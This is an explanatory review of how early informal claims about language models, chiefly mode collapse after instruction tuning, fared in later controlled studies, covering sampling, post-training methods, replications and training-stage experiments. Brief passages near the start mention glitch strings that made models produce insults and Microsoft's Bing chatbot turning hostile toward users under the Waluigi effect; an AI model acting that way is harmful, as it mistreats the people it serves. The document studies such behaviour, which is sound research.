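# Which early claims about language model behaviour survived systematic testing

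## What did the early experimenters claim, and how can such claims be tested?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it lists what could come next, with a probability for each possibility. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable poems and paragraphs on almost any subject. Nobody had a good explanation for why it behaved as it did. Over the next three years, a few enthusiasts and independent researchers spent long hours with GPT-3 and its successors and posted what they noticed on the forum LessWrong, on blogs and on social media. Some of it sounded far-fetched. They claimed that models trained to follow instructions kept giving the same few answers, that certain meaningless strings made a model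 produce insults, and that training a chatbot to be polite made it easier to turn rude. Another claim, now known as the simulator framing, was that a language model produces characters without being any one of them.

Researchers have since tested several of these claims in controlled experiments, with mixed results. Interpreting the results requires some vocabulary and a way of breaking a claim into its parts.

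### How a language model produces text

Before a model can process a passage, software splits the passage into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which includes ordinary words and fragments such as "ysics" and "ignty". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) describe these fragments as pieces of familiar words that rarely occur alone.

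The prompt is the text that a user supplies. The model uses it to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a process called sampling, a program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt usually diverge after a few tokens, because each draw changes the text on which all later probabilities depend.

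The probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If the likeliest token has a probability of 99% at every step, a model gives the same fifty-token answer in about 60% of runs. At 50% per step, the chance of that answer falls to about one in a quadrillion. A seemingly modest rise in token probabilities can therefore turn a model that almost never repeats an answer into one that usually gives the same answer.

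Users can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program replaces each token's probability p by p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. If one token has a probability of 90% and the only other token has 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide for people who explore language models by hand, recommends values between 0.5 and just above 1, and reports that text above 1.5 is gibberish for most purposes.

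A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token, usually on an enormous collection of web pages. It has not been trained to be helpful, and it treats a question as the start of a document that could continue in many ways. For example, Cleo Nardo (2023) notes in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that the likely continuation of "What's brown and sticky?" is "A stick", because that is how the joke goes on the internet. Such a model is hard to make consistently useful. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes the struggle to get the base version of GPT-4 to play a reliably helpful assistant.

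### What post-training changes

Post-training is all the training that comes after next-word prediction and turns a base model into an assistant. Developers have three usual methods for it, which they often combine.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's original kind of training on a much smaller set of texts. The developer collects example answers, either written by people or chosen from the best outputs of a model, and trains the model to predict them token by token. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any narrowness in them.

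In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a language model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process would favour giving the top-scoring answer every time, so developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The goal is to find the model π with the highest value of E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where E[r] is the average reward, π₀ is the model before RLHF, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

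Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and trains the language model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, again measured against the starting model.

For a while, OpenAI's customers could send the same prompt through its API to the original GPT-3, called davinci, and to text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Many of the early claims came from people who did this and were struck by the difference.

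### How the early experimenters worked

The most influential of them writes under the name janus. According to the *Preface*, janus was an amateur optics researcher until the summer of 2020, when an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3. They first used it through AI Dungeon, an early application built on the model, and later got direct access. After hundreds of hours they had built their own tool, Loom, and by 2022 they were working at Conjecture, an AI alignment start-up (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

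Loom generates several continuations of a prompt at once and shows them as branches of a tree. The user picks one, generates several continuations of that, and returns to an earlier fork if the text goes stale. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes a routine of generating five to ten continuations near the root and fewer than three a few levels down.

Choosing among branches helps people get a feel for a model, but it is a risky way to gather evidence because their choices shape the text. According to the guide, pruning works like a hidden prompt, since every choice passes information into what the model produces next. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Scott Alexander (2022) quotes a piece of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, generated with GPT-3, in which the characters come close to describing the machinery that writes them. He calls it a "rigged demo" because Janus had explored many branches over a long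 time and chosen a favourite, and Alexander had then quoted the best parts of it. Someone who chooses among five continuations ten times in a row selects one path from almost ten million. Such a transcript shows that the model can produce the text under patient steering, but not how often it would do so without steering.

Janus studied the loss of variety more carefully. For *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), they repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 odd questions such as "Are bugs real?", coloured each token by its probability, and compared the answers with davinci's. To test whether the model was simply behaving as if its temperature were lower, they raised the setting to 1.4 and then to 1.9. They also rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, to see whether the text would return to its original ending. For questions with a one-token answer, they could read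 the probabilities directly, which is more exact than estimating them from samples, and a colleague, Ian McKenzie, plotted the probability of each number from 0 to 100. But the post, which Janus describes as an "infodump" of observations, contains no count of how many prompts they tried or how many showed the effect, and no rule set beforehand for what would qualify.

Rumbelow and Watkins came closest to a systematic search. In early 2023, while at SERI-MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, they were grouping GPT's tokens by similarity for another project and kept finding the same strange strings. They wrote twelve rewordings of a request to repeat a string, then ran all 50,257 tokens through prompts of this kind. They used an older instruction-following version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, because ChatGPT offered no temperature control and OpenAI was changing it daily. Nine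 days after publishing, they added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched.

Nardo's March 2023 post is mostly argument. In it, Nardo argues that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, which is known as the Waluigi effect. Much of the support comes from conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and, Nardo observed, never turned friendly again. These conversations came from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly. A chat that turned hostile and then recovered was less likely to be listed, so the one-way pattern may partly reflect how people compiled the list.

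There is still a case for working in this loose way. A review posted under *Mysteries of mode collapse* argues that little published research studies the open-ended behaviour of language models with questions that arise from watching them, rather than questions chosen in advance. Glitch tokens support this case, since nobody would have designed an experiment on whether a model can repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" without first coming across the problem by accident.

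### Observation, scope and explanation

Statements such as "Instruction-tuned models favour the number 97 because of RLHF" circulated at the time. This one combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The observation here is that text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number when janus asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100. A usable report of this includes the model, the exact prompt, the temperature and the size of the preference. Anyone with access to the same model can then check it in minutes.

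The scope is how widely the observation holds. "Instruction-tuned models" covers many models, but the claim rests mainly on one of them. The number may also be too specific, since Alexander reports that in janus's experiments with a differently worded prompt, the model kept answering 63. The claim could therefore be that models favour 97, that they favour some particular number, or that they give narrow answers in general, and evidence for the first gives little support to the last.

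RLHF is one of many possible explanations for the model's bias towards certain numbers. Another stage of post-training could be responsible, or the question-and-answer format of the prompt. People also have favourite numbers, so a model that faithfully imitates a person picking a number would show a bias without any post-training. Janus recognised this last problem and tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die. Settling the question also requires knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and the company had published very little about that.

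An observation may survive every check even though the explanation attached to it is wrong, and a sound explanation may apply to far fewer models than its author supposed. In forum discussions, people tended to accept the explanation and its supposed scope because the observation was vivid.

### What a test needs

A base-model control gives the same prompts to the base model from which the tuned model was made. Base models have quirks of their own, such as a tendency to repeat themselves, so a quirk in a tuned model can't be attributed to tuning until someone has checked the base model for it. The control also has to use the right base model. Janus notes that davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002, and that a later model, code-davinci-002, was more likely.

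Testing several models, preferably from different developers, guards against mistaking one company's training data for a law of language models.

Small samples give less precise estimates than people tend to expect. If a model answers 97 in 3 runs out of 10, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 7% and 65%. If it does so in 300 runs out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 27% to 33%.

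The last requirement is a measure that the researcher fixes before seeing the results. Suppose someone draws twenty numbers from an even spread over 0 to 100 and then looks for a favourite. In about 87% of such attempts at least one number will come up twice, and a motivated reader can take that as evidence of a favourite. Choosing the measure beforehand removes the temptation. The standard measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂(p), summed over all possible answers. An even spread over the 101 numbers has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. A model that gives one number 70% of the time and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining numbers has an entropy of about 2.9 bits.

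These four features are enough to judge an observation and its scope. Testing an explanation requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause and little else. For RLHF, that means training copies of one base model with and without it and comparing the results. Comparing finished commercial models can't isolate a cause because they differ in too many ways at once.

Each part of a claim can then receive one of four verdicts:

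- **Held.** Studies with a base-model control, several models, many samples and a measure fixed in advance find what the first experimenters described, in about the form they described it. For an explanation, changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour as predicted.
- **Held in a narrower form.** Studies of the same quality find it only in some models, for some prompts or after some kinds of training, or find it much weaker than first reported.
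- **Not supported.** A study that could have detected the effect looked for it and did not find it, or the behaviour appears without its supposed cause. A handful of failed attempts does not earn this verdict, for the same reason that a handful of successes does not earn the first.
- **Untested.** Nobody has run such a study, however many transcripts are in circulation.

Some claims stay in the last group because of how their proponents understand them. *The Compleat Cybornaut* maintains that the simulator framing makes no factual claims of its own about models and is useful only as an evocative way to help a person guess what a model will do. If so, experiments can't test the framing directly, but they can test the guesses once someone writes them down in a form that could turn out false.

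## Do instruction-tuned models give less varied answers than base models?

In November 2022, janus reported that the instruction-following model text-davinci-002 gave very similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly, while the original davinci rarely gave the same answer twice. Janus called this mode collapse, a term researchers already used for image generators that keep producing the same few pictures.

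### What janus saw

At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered the question "Are bugs real?" with nearly the same paragraph every time, explaining that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave each token a probability above 99%. "Are AIs real?" got almost the same template. Janus first suspected that OpenAI's training examples included a diplomatic stock reply to controversial questions, and that the model was using it on a question that only looked controversial.

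The model also repeated itself in fiction. Janus had it write a story in the clipped style of the 4chan message board, narrated by the lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. The lawyer kept leaving soon after the story began. When Janus restarted from a slightly later line, the outcome was essentially the same, except that the Google employee was now usually disappointed or relieved. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have contained many stories of this kind, so memorisation could hardly account for the repetition.

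Variety was easier to measure in the random numbers. The tuned model, text-davinci-002, strongly preferred 97, while the base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. Under other wordings, the tuned model's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described the number as a roll of a fair die, the tuned model favoured the highest number available.

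When janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs and let the model continue at temperature 0, the answer usually returned to its original ending. In one trial they inserted a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, and the answer still closed with exactly the same sentence, which left it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. After several alterations, one answer did end differently, with the opinion that bugs are probably real. Janus called these recurring endings attractors and reported finding none in davinci, even at low temperatures.

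Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers barely changed. At 1.9 they became incoherent, but until the first nonsensical word they were still moving toward the usual conclusion. A higher temperature makes both sensible and nonsensical alternatives more likely, so it can't bring back only the sensible ones.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* also lists prompts that did give varied answers, which people who cited the post tended to forget. When janus wrote the request for a random number as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 spread its probabilities more evenly than davinci did. Putting the same code into a chat format mostly removed the effect.

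### The attempt to reproduce it

Four months later, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They tested text-davinci-003, a newer model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Janus had by then added a correction that text-davinci-002 had probably not been trained with RLHF. On janus's prompt, text-davinci-003's answers did not concentrate on 97.

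The researchers then compared the entropy of next-token probabilities across a base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They used two of janus's prompts asking for a random integer and two new prompts that imitated a Python session and a Unix command line. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. Text-davinci-002 did have concentrated probabilities on janus's two prompts, so the original observation held for the model on which janus had made it. The overall "no pattern" result is weaker than it looks, because janus had already reported that the Python format removes the effect, so there was no reason to expect a difference on the two new prompts.

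They also repeated the lawyer story with davinci, at temperature 0.3. In six of ten completions somebody left, usually the lawyer. Three repeated endlessly, and one did neither. The early departure was therefore not unique to the tuned model, although a temperature of 0.3 narrows any model's choices and ten completions is a small sample.

Commenters objected that the post had used davinci as the base model, when both tuned models came from code-davinci-002. The researchers added code-davinci-002 and made it the main comparison. Their most striking result had been that davinci showed by far the lowest entropy on one prompt, but they found no equally clear case for code-davinci-002. Another commenter reported that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from public access, so outsiders would soon be unable to repeat the comparison.

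In one reply, a commenter who had spent hours generating Japanese verse reported that text-davinci-002 could switch topics and forms easily, while everything from text-davinci-003 read like a greeting card. The commenter did not dispute the numbers and thought the loss of variety was real, but suspected that token entropy was the wrong way to measure it and that janus's particular examples might be coincidences.

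### What token entropy misses

The commenter's example was an anecdote from janus's post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had told janus about a GPT model that staff accidentally trained too hard towards positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model ended it with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Nobody has published data on this model, but the anecdote illustrates how a model can vary its words and still always return to the same subject.

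Entropy measures variety reasonably well when the answer is a single number. An even choice among the numbers from 0 to 100 has 6.66 bits of entropy. If one number takes half of the probability and the other hundred share the rest equally, entropy falls to ½·log₂2 + ½·log₂200, or 4.32 bits, the same as an even choice among twenty numbers. Even here, entropy understates how repetitive the answers would seem to a user. A model that gives the same answer half the time sounds broken, but it keeps about 65% of the maximum entropy.

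The problem is much worse with stories. Suppose two models write 200-token stories, choosing each token from eight equally likely options. Each choice adds 3 bits, so the wording contributes 600 bits. One model also picks its ending evenly from sixteen possibilities, which adds 4 bits. The other always ends with a wedding, which adds nothing. The totals are 604 and 600 bits, or 3.02 and 3.00 bits per token, which would look the same on a chart. Both models would almost certainly never repeat a text, but after three or four stories a reader would notice that one of them always ends with a wedding.

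*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a story whose hero, Elias, has kept a lighthouse at the edge of the world for forty years and tends a ball of captured nebula in place of a lamp. Few of the story's sentences are stock phrases. The repetition that the title refers to is in the keeper and his lighthouse.

Researchers commonly compare content in two ways. One is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The other is to have a person or a model label what each text is about and then count the labels. Both methods can make mistakes. A writer of the 2023 post told the commenter that they had tried embeddings and given up because the method placed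 similar completions far apart.

### Base models against their own tuned versions

Developers of openly released models publish the base model alongside the tuned one, so researchers have since been able to make the comparison that OpenAI's customers could only approximate. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

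In one test, each model was asked repeatedly for a random integer between 0 and 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread. The tuned versions' answers were about ten times further from even, on a standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts, and strongly favoured 7. Llama-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of Llama, gave 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. People asked for a random digit also tend to pick 7. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, and adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem.

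West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a hide-and-seek game against a program that read each model's probabilities and countered its most likely move, so a predictable player would lose. A perfectly random player would get a net score (wins minus losses, in percentage points) of 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek. The table also gives results from a test in which the models wrote ten random numbers in a row. For the tuned models, it shows the lowest and highest scores among the four versions.

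| Task | Base, 8B | Tuned, 8B | Base, 70B | Tuned, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, net score | −21.6 | −40.1 to −25.4 | −15.0 | −50.1 to −21.3 |
| Hide-and-seek, net score | 33.8 | −55.2 to −13.0 | 51.0 | −38.0 to 6.2 |
| Ten numbers in a row, distance from an even spread (lower is better) | 13.9 | 52.3 to 129.1 | 29.2 | 18.3 to 43.6 |

The base model's choices were closer to an even spread than the tuned models' in every game comparison. But when the large models wrote numbers in sequence, three of the four tuned versions were closer to even than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats, as people do, which made their sequences more predictable. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers typically contain about three repeats, and so did the base model's sequences, but the tuned models' sequences most often had none.

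West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics, then ran contests in which people made 720 pairwise comparisons. The base model's poem won on originality in all four topics and never won on pleasantness. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Each contest included only five poems per model, so this evidence is suggestive at best, though it fits the commenter's complaint about greeting cards.

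Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing during ordinary writing. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It equals 2^H, where H is the average entropy per token in bits, the same conversion that turned 4.32 bits into twenty numbers above. They drew fifty samples per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and their tuned versions, on tasks that included exam questions, news, stories and random strings. Tuning typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer the drop could be tenfold, from about 12 options to 1.2.

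The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and tuned models, so a fair comparison has to account for length. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor drops quickly once its answer opens with a short phrase typical of assistants, such as "Sure". They suspect that the base model can already produce these predictable continuations and that tuning steers text toward them.

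The branching factor still measures tokens, so the wedding objection applies to it. Other comparisons come closer to measuring content. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version each invent 100 customers and write their reviews of a coffee machine. The chat model's customers came from three countries, had six of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, were all between 28 and 35 years old, and were almost all women. Nearly all of them loved the coffee machine. The base model's customers covered all sixteen types and ranged in age from under ten to almost seventy, though about 80% of them were men.

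Mohammadi also collected 200 continuations of the words "Grace Hopper was" from each model. The average similarity between continuations, measured by the distinctive words they shared, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. On another prompt, the entropy among the five most likely tokens averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. He also repeated janus's alteration test by changing "She was" to "She was not" in the chat model's biography of Hopper. The continuation accounted for the change and then returned to one of the model's usual versions. This is the closest thing to a replication of the attractor claim, but it is a worked illustration on one small model, with no count of how often the return happens.

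*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured variety of content more directly. It had base models of several sizes and families, along with their official tuned versions, continue "Once upon a time". It then labelled each story's content and calculated the entropy of the labels, which ignores differences of wording. The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied. The loss generally grew with model size, though in the Llama family variety stayed roughly constant when the prompt asked for several stories at once.

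*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a similar gap on factual questions in a newer model family. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of questions people often get wrong, ten times per question. Software then grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. This method is crude because it counts different wordings of the same fact as different answers, so the base model's figure probably overstates its variety of opinion. The developer also partly wanted less variety on questions with one correct answer.

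The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that a base model's variety includes its failures, such as replies that go off topic, misread the request or make no sense. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on open-ended user requests. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned model's, but a reward model rated the tuned model's answers 5.95 times as high. Some of the variety lost in tuning was not worth keeping, though the share is unknown. The random-number experiment is stronger evidence because West and Potts counted only valid numbers, and no valid number is a worse answer than another.

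The often-cited *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) found that one instruction-tuned model was more repetitive than two others, but it did not test a base model. Hamilton generated 4,374 stories with three successive OpenAI models, asking each for stories by authors who varied in education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, returned to the same topics and to names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, whichever author the prompt described. The two older models, one of them text-davinci-003, did so much less. Gpt-3.5-turbo differed from them in more than the amount of tuning, so tuning may not explain the difference. The evidence is also mostly a density plot and a reading of the stories.

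### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that tuned models repeat one another as well as themselves. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real users' conversations and had more than seventy models answer each one fifty times, reporting 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from rival companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers appeared to form two clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

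The study has no comparison with base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the resemblance. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list shared training data and contamination with AI-written text among the possible causes. The size of the effect is also in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined part of the original data and collected new answers from fifteen more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

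Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, which was pairs of answers to different requests. Such pairs have a similarity of only about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request will look close by comparison, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is a good deal smaller than the first comparison suggested.

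The claim that the answers form two clusters did not hold up either, though the answers were hardly more varied than it suggested. Among 750 new metaphors for time, 80.5% used a river. In the older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it was a favourable example for the claim that models give similar answers.

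People have compared time to a river since antiquity, however, and neither study compared the models with a human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers but gave up because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions. Until someone obtains a human sample, we know from the river metaphor that models agree with one another, but not whether they agree more than people would.

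### How far the claim holds

By the standard set out earlier, janus's observation **held**. Tuned models vary their answers to a repeated prompt less than their base models do. Researchers have found this with large samples in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and it appears in tokens, word choice and the labelled content of stories. The specific examples did not generalise. The preference for 97 was specific to text-davinci-002, Llama's favourite number between 0 and 10 was 7, and the departing lawyer also appeared in the base model davinci. The claim about attractors, that altered answers return to their old ending and that this sets tuned models apart from base models, is still systematically **untested**.

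The claim that instruction tuning makes answers less varied **held in a narrower form**, because the loss of variety depends on what the user asks for and how researchers measure it. The claim is best supported for many answers to one prompt, and the evidence across different prompts is mixed. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites one study in which tuned models used a wider vocabulary than their base models but expressed a narrower range of meanings, and another in which the loss was smaller across prompts than within one.

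Rewording the prompt also recovers some of the variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as casting the model as a poet who avoids clichés, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts may have spread the answers more evenly over much the same ideas.

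For today's commercial chatbots, the claim is partly an inference. Nobody outside the companies can compare Claude, Gemini or the current GPT models with their base versions, because the developers don't offer those to the public. The fifteen recent models in that study averaged a similarity of 0.805 between answers to the same prompt, about what Jiang and colleagues found in older models, so newer models have not obviously regained variety.

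## Which part of training removes the variety?

*Mysteries of mode collapse* was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within weeks janus removed the last three words, because several credible sources had told them that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002.

### How the first explanation failed

In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus tried to work out how they had made the mistake. They couldn't remember when they had started treating the idea as fact. For months they had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, some of whom they assumed knew how OpenAI worked, and nobody had objected. Janus suspected that they had taken this silence as confirmation. Others on LessWrong and Twitter were making the same assumption, and janus apologised for helping it spread.

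The narrow answers had also seemed to point to RLHF. Next-word prediction rewards a model for probabilities that match how often each continuation really occurs, so it should not lead a base model to assign 99% probability to one particular sentence about bugs. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores best, which is known to reduce entropy. But the reasoning was circular, because janus inferred from the narrow answers that OpenAI had used RLHF and then used RLHF to explain them.

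OpenAI had published almost nothing that could have settled the question. A side note in a blog post mentioned only a "similar but slightly different" training method that used the same human feedback data. The company later described this method, called FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the later text-davinci-003.

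This does not fully rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models and that probably very few came from base models. A commenter on janus's correction pointed out that if one of those earlier models had been through RLHF and already had the same habits, fine-tuning would have copied them. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* called this unlikely because text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have supplied the examples, and its habits reveal little about the models that did.

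Fine-tuning on rated answers is also closer to RLHF than it sounds. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters award top marks to 60% of the A answers and 40% of the B answers. A model that imitates only the top-rated answers will choose A 60% of the time. If the developer repeats the process with each new model, A reaches 88% after five rounds in total. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such rounds text-davinci-002 and its predecessors went through.

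### What imitation and reward do to probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its examples, so it preserves variety only if the examples are varied. Developers now often have one or two strong models write the examples because this is cheaper than paying people. A model trained on a million answers from two other models learns only the range of answers those two give.

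RLHF works differently, because the model is not copying a fixed set of texts. As described earlier, developers usually look for the model π that maximises E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. This problem has an exact solution. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so the quantity r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer y. Solving for π gives

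π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Many papers use β for the inverse of the penalty weight and write exp(β·r) instead. Either way, the new probability is the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one at 1.0 and the other at 1.1. The better answer rises to only 52% with β = 1, but to 73% with β = 0.1 and 99.3% with β = 0.02. At that last setting, users will almost never see the lower-scoring answer, even though raters may barely prefer the other. Training with β = 0.02 can also reverse the model's original preference, raising the better answer from 10% to 94%.

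Developers want some of this narrowing. When a model assigns an 80% probability to a claim, a helpful assistant should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. But the formula concentrates probability in the same way when a user asks for a story, where the narrowing has no benefit.

The Conjecture researchers instead argued that the penalty ties an RLHF model to its base model and so should protect entropy, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such tie. Whether it does depends on β, as the formula shows. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers also doubted that RLHF needs special measures against collapse, and recalled that Anthropic had found the penalty might make no difference in its own training.

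The penalty also measures the same thing as token entropy, so it would hardly register a loss of variety in endings. For the storyteller in the previous section, always choosing the wedding would add only 4 bits to the penalty over a whole story. Even a fairly strict penalty could let the model give up all its variety of endings for a small gain in reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the pursuit of average reward produces collapse by itself, however well the model explores. They consider a model that chooses among fixed answers and learns by gradient ascent, which means taking small steps in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then for any two answers i and j

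d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ.

The most important factor is p, the answer's probability, which multiplies each advantage. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the two good answers have the same advantage, 0.2. But the push on the first is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the push on the second is only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The first answer pulls ahead because the model already gave it more often, and its lead increases the push.

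Sinha and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that collapse is unavoidable, even among equally good answers. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If several answers tie for best, their advantages shrink as the worse answers disappear, and the drift among them slows. A KL penalty also gives the process an equilibrium, the formula above, at which the odds between any two answers are finite.

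Sinha and colleagues' experiment supports the more modest claim that weighting by probability contributes to collapse. They divided each answer's reward by how often the model gave it, which cancels the weighting, and changed nothing else. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary training led the program to a single destination, while the altered version found all of them. The altered version's distance from the ideal spread was 0.003, against 0.028 for ordinary training. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report less collapse when they trained language models with the altered reward on reasoning tasks and molecule design.

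### The Olmo 3 experiment

These mechanisms could all operate in the same model, so we can't tell from theory which stage of training removes the most variety. Three earlier experiments pointed to different stages: supervised fine-tuning in reasoning, DPO in storytelling, and the reward stage in creative tasks.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that the training examples mattered more than the method. They used the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the training data and a saved copy, or checkpoint, after each stage. The study covers thirteen 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, one of the base model and twelve from three training lines.

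The Think line teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and was followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line went through the same stages but learned to answer directly, from about 2.2 million examples with a broader range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model. Its six variants differed mostly in the kind of task they rewarded.

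Karouzos and colleagues gave the models fifteen tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested values. They collected sixteen answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, for about 500 prompts in most tasks. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of variety was the average distance between the embeddings of the sixteen answers. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's.

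| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

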